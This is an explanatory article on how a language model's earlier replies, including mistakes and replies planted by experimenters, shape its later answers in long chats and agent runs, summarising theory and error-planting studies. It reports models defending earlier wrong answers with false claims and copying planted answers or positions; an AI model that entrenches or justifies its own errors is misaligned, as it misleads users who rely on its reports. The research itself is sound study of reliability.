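# How language models' own earlier outputs affect reliability in long conversations and agent runs

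## How a model's earlier output becomes its input

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text from all the text before it. During a long conversation, or a long task that a model carries out on its own, the model's own output makes up a growing share of that text. If an early reply contains a mistake, the mistake becomes part of the input for every later prediction, in the same form as correct text. Models tend to become less reliable as conversations and tasks get longer, and this reuse of earlier output may be part of the reason. Its effect is hard to measure because long exchanges also differ from short ones in other ways.

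### One token at a time

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short fragments that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. The model computes a probability for every candidate next token, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. The probability of a whole reply y₁, y₂, …, yₙ to a text x is therefore a product:

P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

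Every factor after the first is conditioned on some of the model's own output. The procedure never goes back to change a token. A model can write a correction later, but the original stays in the text.

The context is all the text a model reads before producing its next output: instructions, user messages, results from tools, and its own earlier replies. Its maximum size, called the context window, is now a million tokens on many models, according to *Context windows*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic.

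Suppose a user gives a model the payments 12, 20 and 13, one at a time, and asks it to keep a running total. The model answers 12, then 32, then 47, but the last total should be 45.

When the fourth payment comes, the model has no memory of the first three. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", so the chat application sends the whole exchange again: the original request, the earlier payments, every reply including the 47, and the new payment. A turn is one input to the model and its reply. The assistant history is the part of the context that the model wrote in earlier turns, here 12, 32 and 47. OpenAI and Anthropic can also store the conversation on their servers so that the application doesn't have to resend it, but the model still has to read it, and OpenAI still bills the earlier tokens as input.

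So all that remains of the model's third answer is the text "47" in a message labeled "assistant". A developer can replace that text, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* allows "synthetic assistant messages", which are replies that Claude never gave. This is convenient for programmers, and a line of research depends on it because it lets an experimenter change what a model appears to have said without changing anything else.

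### What an agent adds, and what drops out

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool call, the surrounding software runs the command, appends the output to the context, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a message for the user. An agent doing the bookkeeping above would open the ledger itself, read a line, write down a total, and go on to the next file.

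Bolin and Anthropic both use "turn" to mean everything from the user's message to the final answer. If a turn is instead defined as one input and one reply, a single Codex "turn" can contain hundreds of them, and each one adds to the assistant history.

Codex also gives each message a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant, so the model's own earlier output is meant to have the least weight. Whether models actually give it the least weight has to be tested.

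Because a context can't grow forever, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items when the token count passes a threshold. Engineers call this compaction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarize its own history. The summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, leaves out redundant tool outputs, and goes into a new context with the five files the agent opened most recently. Developers can also clear old tool results, which Anthropic's engineers consider one of the safest forms of compaction. Many agents also keep notes in a file outside the context and read them back later. A Claude model playing Pokémon kept tallies this way over thousands of game steps.

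All of these methods favor conclusions over the evidence for them. The ledger lines go and "total so far: 47" stays.

Models differ more in how they treat earlier reasoning. A thinking model is one trained by reinforcement learning to write out reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning was normally dropped when the turn ended. OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 do not, by default, see reasoning from earlier turns, while the GPT-5.6 models do. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists Claude Opus from version 4.5, Claude Sonnet from 4.6, and the Fable and Mythos models as keeping old reasoning. Earlier Opus and Sonnet models drop it, as do the small Haiku models before 5.5. Within a single tool loop, both companies' models keep their reasoning in view. In later turns, a model that drops its reasoning sees only its earlier answer of 47, while one that keeps it also sees the working, including whatever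 mistake produced the 47. Anthropic states that keeping old reasoning does not harm performance, but this is a vendor's claim about its own default, and results from models that drop their reasoning may not apply to models that keep it.

### Four ways the 47 can matter

The fourth payment is 6, which should bring the total to 51.

Suppose the model answers 53. It has correctly added 6 to 47, but 47 was already wrong. This is an inherited error, a wrong result that follows from correctly processing an earlier wrong value. Such errors can be recognized by comparing each answer with the model's previous answer as well as with the truth. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a similar running sum and used two scores to make this distinction. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which a given turn's update is correct, given the model's state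 before that turn. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes up to a given step. If a model makes one error that leaves the total 2 too high and then adds correctly, every later update counts as correct for turn accuracy, but the run counts as a failure for task accuracy from the error onward. The total stays exactly 2 too high, and this constant gap indicates that the later errors are inherited rather than new.

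A wrong value in the context does not have to spread. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports an experiment on single answers in which researchers altered one step of a model's written reasoning, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. When a judge classified the results, about 28% of the continuations carried the error through to a wrong answer, 27% corrected it explicitly, and 45% reached the right answer without mentioning it. When simple rules replaced the judge, the share that carried the error through was 43%, so the exact split deserves little trust. In the running-sum task, a model would make the same kind of silent correction if it read a wrong total of 47, received 6, and wrote the correct total, 51. Turn accuracy, taken literally, would count that turn as wrong because 47 plus 6 is not 51.

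If the model now answers 54, it has made a new mistake on top of the old one. This may be self-conditioning, in which a model's own earlier mistakes in its context make new mistakes more likely. One wrong answer cannot establish this, because models sometimes make mistakes anyway, and a difficult task will produce errors early and late without the early ones causing the late ones. Task difficulty could also explain a strong correlation between early and late errors across thousands of real conversations. To test for self-conditioning, an experimenter can run the same conversation many times with the faulty replies in place and many times with a healed history, in which correct replies replace the faulty ones, and count new mistakes at the same turn. The length and the payments are identical in both versions, so a higher rate of new mistakes under the faulty history must come from the earlier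 errors.

Self-conditioning may also make new mistakes resemble earlier ones. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts at a problem into the context of 11 models and saw performance fall by 10–20% over eight reasoning tasks. They compared the structure of the solutions by measuring how many edits turn one into another, and found that the new attempts repeated error patterns from the failed ones. If the 47 came from reading 13 as 15, we might therefore see further misreadings of that kind, which simple inheritance would give no reason to expect.

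The healed history can also test whether context length alone lowers accuracy. If a model given a hundred payments, with every earlier total correct, still does worse on the hundredth than on the third, errors in the context can't be the cause. The cause is then long-context degradation, a fall in accuracy due to the length of the context, whether or not it contains errors. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) isolated length more drastically by padding problems with blank space. One of their examples sets x1 to 100, x2 equal to x1 and x3 to x2 plus 46, and asks for x3. Without padding, the model correctly answered 146. With 25,000 spaces inserted before the question, it restated all the conditions correctly and worked out that x2 was 100, but then concluded that it did not have the value of x2. The models tested are now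 old, and the size of the effect varied a lot even among them. With 30,000 tokens of white space, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about seven points on school mathematics but did not fall on a task that asked it to add three numbers from a list.

Length and earlier errors can both reduce accuracy in the same output. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) separated the two effects by altering individual items inside long answers. Errors spread from a corrupted beginning, and accuracy also fell, within limits, as the answer grew. The correctness of the whole preceding text mattered more than the correctness of the part just before. In the running sum, the correctness of all earlier totals would therefore predict the next error better than the correctness of the latest total alone.

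The last possibility is that the 47 came from an early assumption rather than a slip in arithmetic. The model may have included a bank fee of 2 in the total before the user had mentioned fees. Three payments later, the user says that fees don't count, so the model should subtract the 2. If it keeps adding to the old figure, the later totals will be off by the same constant amount, just as they would be with an inherited error. The difference is that the context now contains a reason to revise the total. One way to test for this is to remove the model's early reply, leave the user's messages in place, and ask again. If the model then leaves out the fee, it could already interpret the user's remark correctly, and its own earlier reply was preventing it from applying it.

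*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a real conversation. A user asked for code using UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data as a flat map, and three turns later asked for a different method, t-SNE, instead. When the model's UMAP reply was in the context, the model carried a setting from the old code into the new code, which caused a bug. It wrote correct code when that reply was removed. The setting could have been correct for the original request and still been wrong for the new one.

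One run can contain all four problems. Self-conditioning can produce a mistake that carries into later turns, when the context is already long enough to reduce reliability by itself. A transcript will usually show that something went wrong and at which turn, but finding out why requires changing one thing and running the model again.

### Before a serious step

Suppose an agent is going through a company's books and has been told to freeze a supplier's account if payments without an invoice total more than 46. Early on it finds three such payments, of 12, 20 and 13, and records the total as 47 instead of 45. Two hundred turns later, it has finished everything else and must decide whether to freeze the account. By then the 47 may appear in a note, a summary and a plan, which look like three separate pieces of evidence but all depend on the same addition.

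The right response depends on what went wrong. If the 47 is a slip, adding up the three payments again will expose it. If earlier mistakes are making new ones more likely, rechecking in the same context is less useful than it seems, because the faulty history is still there. Cheng and colleagues found that even successful self-verification did not remove the effect they measured. If length is the problem, it may help to copy the three ledger lines into a short, fresh prompt. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o recite the relevant evidence before solving a problem and saw a modest gain of up to 4% on one benchmark. If the 47 rests on an assumption about fees, none of these methods will work. Every recount that includes the fee will give 47 again, and the agreement will look like confirmation, so someone has to ask what the total was supposed to include.

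Compaction makes all of these checks harder. An agent deciding whether to freeze an account has a fairly good reason to see a raw tool result again, although Anthropic's engineers defend clearing old results by asking why an agent would need to. They also warn that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes apparent later. An agent that has lost such details has to open the ledger again, because its context now holds only its own statement of what the ledger contained.

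To study how often each of these problems occurs, researchers have modeled error growth mathematically, planted mistakes in a model's history, and replayed simulated and real conversations with the model's replies altered or removed. They have also compared models with and without reasoning, examined the records of long agent runs, and tested remedies such as editing the history or starting over.

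## What theory predicts when errors raise the chance of more errors

The simplest model of a long run leaves feedback out. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened earlier, and a single mistake ruins the run. The chance of t correct steps in a row is then p^t. To find the number of steps H that the model can complete with probability s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms:

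H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 0.5, meaning a 50% chance of a clean run, a model that is right 99% of the time reaches 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time reaches 693. Sinha and colleagues, who derive this formula, see this as good news because an improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a short test, lets the model complete ten times as many steps. Others have drawn gloomier conclusions from similar premises, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who presented a slide in 2023 titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive means that a model's output becomes its input). The horizon depends heavily on how much reliability the user needs. For a 90% chance of a clean run, the 99% model reaches only 10 steps.

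The formula assumes that each step has the same risk of error, independent of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects itself. Long runs would be less reliable than the formula predicts if errors made further errors more likely, which is called self-conditioning, and more reliable if the model repaired some of its mistakes.

### Adding feedback

Here is an illustration, with numbers that don't come from any real model. Let the chance of a new mistake on each turn be a + b × f, where f is the fraction of earlier turns that contained a new mistake, a is the error rate with a clean history, and b is the strength of the feedback. In the long run the fraction of mistakes has to equal the chance that produces it, so f = a + b × f, which gives

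f = a / (1 − b)

With a = 0.01, the long-run error rate is 1% without feedback, 2% at b = 0.5 and 10% at b = 0.9.

When feedback is strong, the error rate takes a very long time to reach its long-run level. At b = 0.9, the average error rate over many runs is only about 4.7% after 100 turns and 5.8% after 1,000. This would appear as a slow decline in turn accuracy, which could look much like long-context degradation. In this model, a healed history sets f to zero, so any remaining decline comes from a rise in a. Planting more errors before a fixed turn measures b.

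Early mistakes also raise the chance of another mistake more than late ones do. A mistake on the first turn makes f equal to 1, and at b = 0.9 the chance of a mistake on the second turn rises to 91%. After 99 clean turns, a mistake on turn 100 raises the next chance only from 1% to 1.9%. The straight-line form probably makes the effect of early mistakes too large, which is one reason not to rely on it too heavily.

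Self-conditioning cannot affect task accuracy at all. The runs that still count as successes contain no earlier mistakes to condition on. The chance of t clean turns is (1 − a)^t for every value of b, so about half of all runs have failed by turn 69 whether b is 0 or 0.9. If task accuracy falls faster than a constant error rate would allow, something else is responsible, such as the length of the context. (There is a small loophole. A mistake that nobody scores, like a misread date that doesn't change the total, can sit in a "perfect" run and make the first scored mistake more likely.)

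Feedback affects turn accuracy after a run's first mistake and the odds of recovery. How much this matters depends on the task. If an agent's first wrong action permanently freezes a supplier's account, only *a* matters. A coding agent that can make a dozen mistakes and still deliver a working program depends heavily on *b*.

### Learners that leave the expert's path

Robotics researchers studied this problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to drive or play a game by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a learner's own actions determine which situations it meets next, which breaks the standard assumption that training and test situations come from the same distribution. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visited, its expected number of mistakes over T steps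 can grow as fast as T²ε, compared with Tε if errors were independent.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition for why errors compound. If a learner that has made no mistakes so far has probability ε of making one at each step, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, that means about 5 wrong steps per run on average, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

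The T² bound counts every departure from the expert, including errors inherited from earlier slips, so it does not measure self-conditioning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a 2006 example by Kääriäinen to show that errors can grow quadratically. The formula in that example describes a sequence with two possible values, in which a slip makes every later output wrong until another slip flips it back. At a 1% slip rate, about 29 of 100 outputs are wrong on average, and nearly all of them are inherited, because the predictor slips only about once.

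*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem closer to self-conditioning. A human driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking now, so a car that learns from human driving can predict the next action very well by repeating the last one. If it brakes by mistake, it then keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues argue that when the learner can see everything relevant, this happens because the data is limited or the learner is too simple to match the expert, and not because the learner confuses cause and effect, as earlier researchers had proposed. If the learner can match the expert exactly, more data drives ε to zero and errors don't compound. If it can't, and its mistakes lead to situations the expert never encountered, quadratic growth in T is unavoidable without further input from the expert. In the middle case, where the expert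 visits every situation at least occasionally, growth is linear in T, multiplied by a factor that is larger when those visits are rarer. Language models may be nearer this middle case, since their training text contains many examples of people making mistakes and fixing them.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert labels the situations it reached with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. Their bound on the extra loss is uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the extra loss grows in proportion to T. If the action can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

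### Exposure bias

The same gap exists in text generation. In training, a network normally predicts each word from the correct earlier words, but in use it predicts from words it produced itself. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that an early mistake can put the network into a state that never occurred in training, where it quickly makes more mistakes. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

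Bengio and colleagues addressed this problem by choosing at random, for each word during training, whether to feed the network the correct word or its own guess. They used its guesses more often as training went on. On image captions, this raised a standard score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Feeding in random words instead of the network's guesses gave 29.2, so most of the gain seems to have come from practice on the network's own output. Feeding in only its own output from the start lowered the score to 11.2.

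Ranzato and colleagues found a flaw in the method. The training target is still the next word of the reference text, whatever the network has written. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk", training pushes it to write "walk" a second time. They used reinforcement learning instead, which lets the network finish its own sentence and then scores the result.

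Both groups worked with recurrent networks that are tiny by current standards. Today's chat models also get a good deal of reinforcement learning on their own outputs, so exposure bias in its original form describes them less well than it describes models trained only to predict text.

### Mistakes as evidence about the author

In the exposure bias account, errors lead to more errors because the model is working from unfamiliar text. The in-context inference account is nearly the opposite. Text with mistakes in it is familiar to the model, which continues it with more mistakes because that is what usually follows.

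The account starts from in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that a model has to infer hidden properties of a document in order to continue it coherently, and that it applies the same inference to a prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) likewise treats a model's output as the result of inference over hidden "concepts" c. In symbols:

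P(next text | context) = Σ P(next text | context, c) × P(c | context), summed over all c

Now let c be the kind of author who is writing. Sinha and colleagues suggest such a link as a possible explanation of self-conditioning: correct examples in the context make correct answers more likely, and wrong examples make them less likely.

Suppose 95% of authors are careful and get 1% of their sums wrong, while 5% are careless and get half of them wrong. Before any evidence, the predicted error rate is 3.45%. After one observed error, the probability that the author is careless is

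(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72

and the predicted chance of another error is 0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.01, or about 37%. If ten correct turns accompany the error, the prediction drops to about 1.1%.

| History | Chance that the author is careless | Predicted chance of an error next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 3.5% |
| 1 error | 72% | 37% |
| 1 error, 10 correct | 0.3% | 1.1% |
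| 2 errors, 10 correct | 12% | 7% |
| 3 errors, 10 correct | 88% | 44% |

Each error multiplies the odds that the author is careless by 50, and each correct turn roughly halves them, so it takes about six correct turns to cancel one error. After a mostly correct history, one mistake barely changes the chance of another error, but two or three raise it sharply, unlike in the linear feedback described above.

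If a model drew its answers from exactly the predictions in this example, about 95% of its runs would settle at a 1% error rate and 5% at a 50% error rate, the same split as among the authors it learned from. Its error rate averaged over all runs would be 3.45% on every turn. Planted errors would still greatly increase later errors. So inference about the author can explain why earlier errors lead to more errors, but in this form it can't explain the drop in average turn accuracy that Sinha and colleagues observed as runs got longer. Explaining that drop requires another factor, such as context length or unfamiliar states.

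There is also something wrong with the inference. An error does tell a reader about an unknown human author. When the model itself produced the error, its ability to add is the same as it was a turn ago. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this general problem a delusion: an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about its task. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, explains the difference in terms of a hidden fact θ, an action a and a later observation o. A reader who watches someone else act should compute

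P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

When an agent chooses the action a itself, without knowing θ, its choice carries no information about θ. The agent should therefore leave out the middle factor, P(a | θ), but next-word prediction includes it.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that is asked who wrote a paper. The model doesn't have the answer and guesses "Maxwell". The guess is now in the context, where it looks like a statement from someone who knew the answer, and the model goes on to elaborate on Maxwell's authorship.

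According to Ortega and colleagues, this kind of delusion can't arise when there are no hidden facts behind the actions. In the running-total example, a model that can still see the payments of 12, 20 and 13 doesn't need to treat its own 47 as evidence. Once compaction has removed the payments, they become hidden facts, and the model can mistake the 47 for evidence about them, as in the Maxwell example.

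### Models that repair their mistakes

These predictions may be too pessimistic for models that correct their mistakes. Suppose that on each turn, a correct running total goes wrong with probability ε and the model repairs a wrong one with probability r. The share of turns with a wrong total then settles at ε / (ε + r). If ε is 1%, that share is about 9% when r is 10% and 2% when r is 50%. Every run eventually goes wrong and stays wrong only if r = 0, which is the assumption behind p^t. Task accuracy doesn't count these repairs, so it can greatly understate the quality of a model's final answers.

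Training could plausibly raise r. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning shifts models away from the most likely continuation and toward success at the task. Under the in-context account, a visible correction might even help, since careful authors correct their mistakes. But the objection depends on the model noticing its errors. A model that catches addition errors may never question the bank fee, and some actions can't be undone.

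*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) provides the best theoretical support for training on a model's own behavior, though it concerns future actions rather than past errors. The predictor in the paper learned from many players and now picks the actions associated with winning. In one example, a racer chooses between a forest path, which wins with probability 3/4, and a ridge, which wins for certain if the racer turns the right way at a later fork and otherwise ends in a chasm. Players who choose at random win half the time on the ridge, so the predictor favors the forest, 60% to 40%. The predictor itself would never turn toward the chasm, because nobody wins that way, but it picks its first move as if a worse player were going to make the second.

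Retraining the predictor on its own runs replaces that worse player with the predictor itself. Karwowski and Douglas prove that the average reward never falls from one round of retraining to the next. If the starting model gives every action some chance, the process converges on an optimal policy. The proofs cover tasks of fixed length with a defined reward, and the experiments used 140 small random problems with 4 to 122 states. This setting differs considerably from a chat assistant's, since a long conversation rarely comes with a reward for each turn.

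Douglas and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the question of past outputs. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game. The other five settings changed between games, and only the experts knew them. The network learned to expect the lock to open once the player had set the last switches, which was true for the experts but not when the network was guessing. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, with the failures labeled as failures. The gap between its predicted and actual chance of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities. It still didn't know the five changing settings, and the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

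## Experiments that plant errors in a model's history

A model that has given a wrong answer often goes on to defend it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with at least one false claim. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%, so both had the knowledge to avoid most of these mistakes. Zhang and colleagues proposed that a model over-commits to an early mistake and then makes others it would otherwise have avoided. They called this hallucination snowballing.

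This doesn't quite show that the first answer caused the later claims, because a model can be good at checking claims and still make errors when writing them, whatever its first answer was. To test whether the first answer is the cause, an experimenter has to choose it for the model and see what the model writes next.

### A running sum with a chosen error rate

Sinha and colleagues did this with a running total, in a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The model is given a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the user sends one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the total so far, and reply with the new total. In the paper's sample dictionary, "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, so if the user sent those words in that order, the correct replies would be 88,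 57 and −7.

The task is deliberately simple, so that only execution can go wrong. An agent that books flights has to plan what to check, know the relevant facts, and carry out the plan, so a failure on step 60 could come from any of these. In the running sum, the words the user gives are the plan and the dictionary is the knowledge. The numbers are random in every run, so no model can have memorized the answers. Their wide range also makes it unlikely that a model with a wrong total will reach the right one by accident.

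Sinha and colleagues ran the task 100 times on each of seven models that anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and Google's Gemma3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models had to give the total without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half the runs contained a mistake, even for the best model, Qwen3-32B. Within each family, larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones.

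The 15-turn figure is easy to overinterpret, because a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would also produce it. Self-conditioning doesn't affect task accuracy, so it can't have contributed to the figure.

The first turn is also easier than the others. The total starts at zero, so the correct reply is just the first word's number. From the second turn on, the model has to look up a number and add it to the total in one step. Some of the early drop probably comes from this change in the task rather than the length of the conversation.

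Results from simpler versions of the task support that reading. When the models only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two numbers, they stayed nearly perfect over long conversations. When they had to keep a running total but received each number directly, they did much better than on the full task, though their accuracy still declined slowly. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping a running total while also looking things up.

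To separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. When none of the replies are wrong (a "healed" history), any loss of accuracy by turn 100 is due to length. Because the turn stays fixed, any further loss as the share of wrong replies rises is due to the earlier mistakes.

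Both effects appeared. With a healed history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than on the first turn, although the easy first turn somewhat exaggerates the drop. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of planted errors rose. This second comparison doesn't involve the first turn and is the paper's best evidence for self-conditioning.

The largest models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B (each with more than 200 billion parameters), were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so context length alone caused almost no degradation over that range. But their accuracy still fell steadily as the planted error rate rose.

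Sinha and colleagues are inconsistent about whether size makes self-conditioning worse. They write in the text that scaling "does not mitigate" the effect, but in a figure caption that scaling increases it. Both statements could describe the same curves. If larger models do much better with a clean history and only slightly better with a faulty one, the gap between the two conditions grows with size, even though the larger model is never worse than the smaller one. The safer conclusion is that size alone did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation of a text, which after a run of wrong totals may be another wrong total.

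A model can be strongly affected by planted errors and still rarely fail in use, because the effect starts only after the model's first mistake, and a model that is nearly perfect on a clean history rarely makes one in 100 turns. Longer runs give more chances for that first mistake, and Sinha and colleagues found that even models that did very well over 100 turns lost accuracy as the task got longer.

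Turn accuracy could in principle produce a false positive, because it counts a silent return to the true total as a mistake. If more planted errors led to more of these repairs, the repairs would look like self-conditioning. That is implausible in this task, because the model would have to work out which earlier total was right and then re-add every number since. Without writing out their working, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models from the main experiment failed when a single turn contained just two words, and even the largest models failed beyond six.

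These results come from models that answer directly. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show the effect.

### Asking the same question again

In the running sum, every turn calls for a new number. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, planted errors in a conversation that repeats the same question. The user asks the question, the researchers insert a wrong answer as the model's reply, and the user asks again without commenting on the answer. The researchers repeated this exchange up to ten times before letting the model answer for itself. In other runs, they left out the earlier replies and had the user suggest the wrong answer.

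The experiments covered 10 models and 10 tasks, though not in every combination. Three commercial models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) responded to geometry problems, programming tasks, controversial claims and open-ended requests. Seven small open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, took multiple-choice tests.

For the 43 geometry problems, the planted answer was the model's most common wrong answer, or a random number if the model never got the problem wrong.

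| Model | Accuracy with nothing planted | After two planted wrong replies | After a wrong suggestion from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

Nam and colleagues summarize the geometry results as a 38% relative drop in accuracy, averaged over the three models and both kinds of planted error. The drop varied widely between models. After the planted replies, GPT-4.1 lost 64% of its original accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 41%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 6%.

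The corresponding figure for programming is 40%. Five planted replies with faulty code reduced accuracy by 36% on average, and a faulty suggestion from the user reduced it by 45%. The researchers gave each model 50 problems that it had already failed once, so starting scores were presumably low, and even a small absolute loss would be a large relative one.

Scores fell further when more mistakes were planted. The researchers varied the number of mistakes for three of the small models and averaged the scores over six tests. Qwen3-4B fell from 65% to 59% after one planted mistake and to 49% after five. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 58% to 48% and then 38%, and Gemma-2-2B fell from 41% to 24% and then 16%. For the last two models, the first mistake accounted for about half or more of the total drop.

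The averages again combine very different results. After five mistakes, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 97% to 95% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 41% to 15% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Copying an answer or making a new mistake

Qwen3-4B's score of 15% is below the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA, whose questions have four options. If the planted mistakes had only made the model less careful, its accuracy should have fallen no lower than 25%, so something was steering it toward wrong answers.

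That something was the planted answer. Nam and colleagues found that after five planted mistakes, 90% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on GPQA were identical to the planted one. They had picked it at random from the three wrong options, so without planting it should attract only about a third of the wrong answers. From these figures we can estimate how often the model chose each kind of answer:

| Qwen3-4B on GPQA Diamond | Right answer | The planted wrong answer | Another wrong answer |
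|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | 41% | about 20% | about 39% |
| Same wrong answer planted five times | 15% | about 77% | about 8% |

These estimates are rough because the accuracies and the 90% come from runs with slightly different settings. But the pattern is clear, and the same calculation gives a similar result for the other two small models. Planting a mistake made all other mistakes less common, so the model was repeating the planted mistake rather than becoming more error-prone in general.

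Planted right answers have the same effect as wrong ones. Nam and colleagues asked each of the seven small models 50 GPQA questions, repeating each question 50 times, and measured how widely the answers spread over the options. The spread shrank as more replies were planted, whether the planted reply was right or wrong.

One of the programming problems shows this with correct code. Three cards with the letters a, b and c lie in a row, and the program has to decide whether at most one swap can put them in order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally counts the letters that are out of place. The researchers planted five copies of a correct but clumsy program that lists the answer for each of the six possible orders. Claude then used the planted approach in all 50 attempts, and it did the same on two of the other four problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never copied the planted approach on four of the five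 problems.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 thus readily copied correct programs, but wrong answers in its history lowered its geometry score by only five points. It may check an earlier answer before repeating it, though the tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

No such check is available for opinions. Nam and colleagues gave the three commercial models 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff, and asked for a yes or a no. With nothing planted, the models switched from their usual side less than 5% of the time. They switched in 28% of cases after two planted replies that took the opposite side, and in 18% when the user strongly took that side. Each planted reply was a single letter, so the models weren't responding to an argument. The comparison with the user isn't quite fair, since the planted view appeared twice and the user's only once, but it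 gives little support to the idea that a model's own earlier output carries the least weight.

Nam and colleagues also argue that being good at a problem offers little protection against planted errors. For GPT-4.1, accuracy on a geometry problem without planted errors barely predicted accuracy with them (a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 would mean that the problems kept the same order of difficulty). Skill at a problem did help Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had correlations of 0.73 and 0.52.

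The design encourages repetition. Five identical questions with five identical answers form such a clear pattern that the most likely continuation is the same answer again. A person asked the question a sixth time might instead suspect that the first five answers were wrong. Real conversations seldom contain this much repetition, except perhaps when a user keeps pasting in the same error message.

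Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, found a large effect without the repetition. They gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, 103 school mathematics problems in full. They then inserted a reply in which the model appeared to have already solved the problem, with a calculation described as checked and an answer that was usually too high by 1. Finally, the user asked for the answer to the original problem. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, although the whole problem was still in the conversation and the model had room to solve it again.

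When the same wrong number appeared as a hint in the user's message, accuracy fell only to 63.1%. Lin and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the model gives its own statements more weight than the user's, because the two versions differ in wording and in where the number appears. The wording does seem to matter. In the hint version, the user told the model to use the number if it was at all consistent with the problem, which suggests checking it first. In the other version, the user asked for the final answer right after the model had apparently calculated one, which a reader could easily take as a request to restate it. The model became less susceptible after further training on conversations of a different kind, scoring 89.3% with the same planted solutions.

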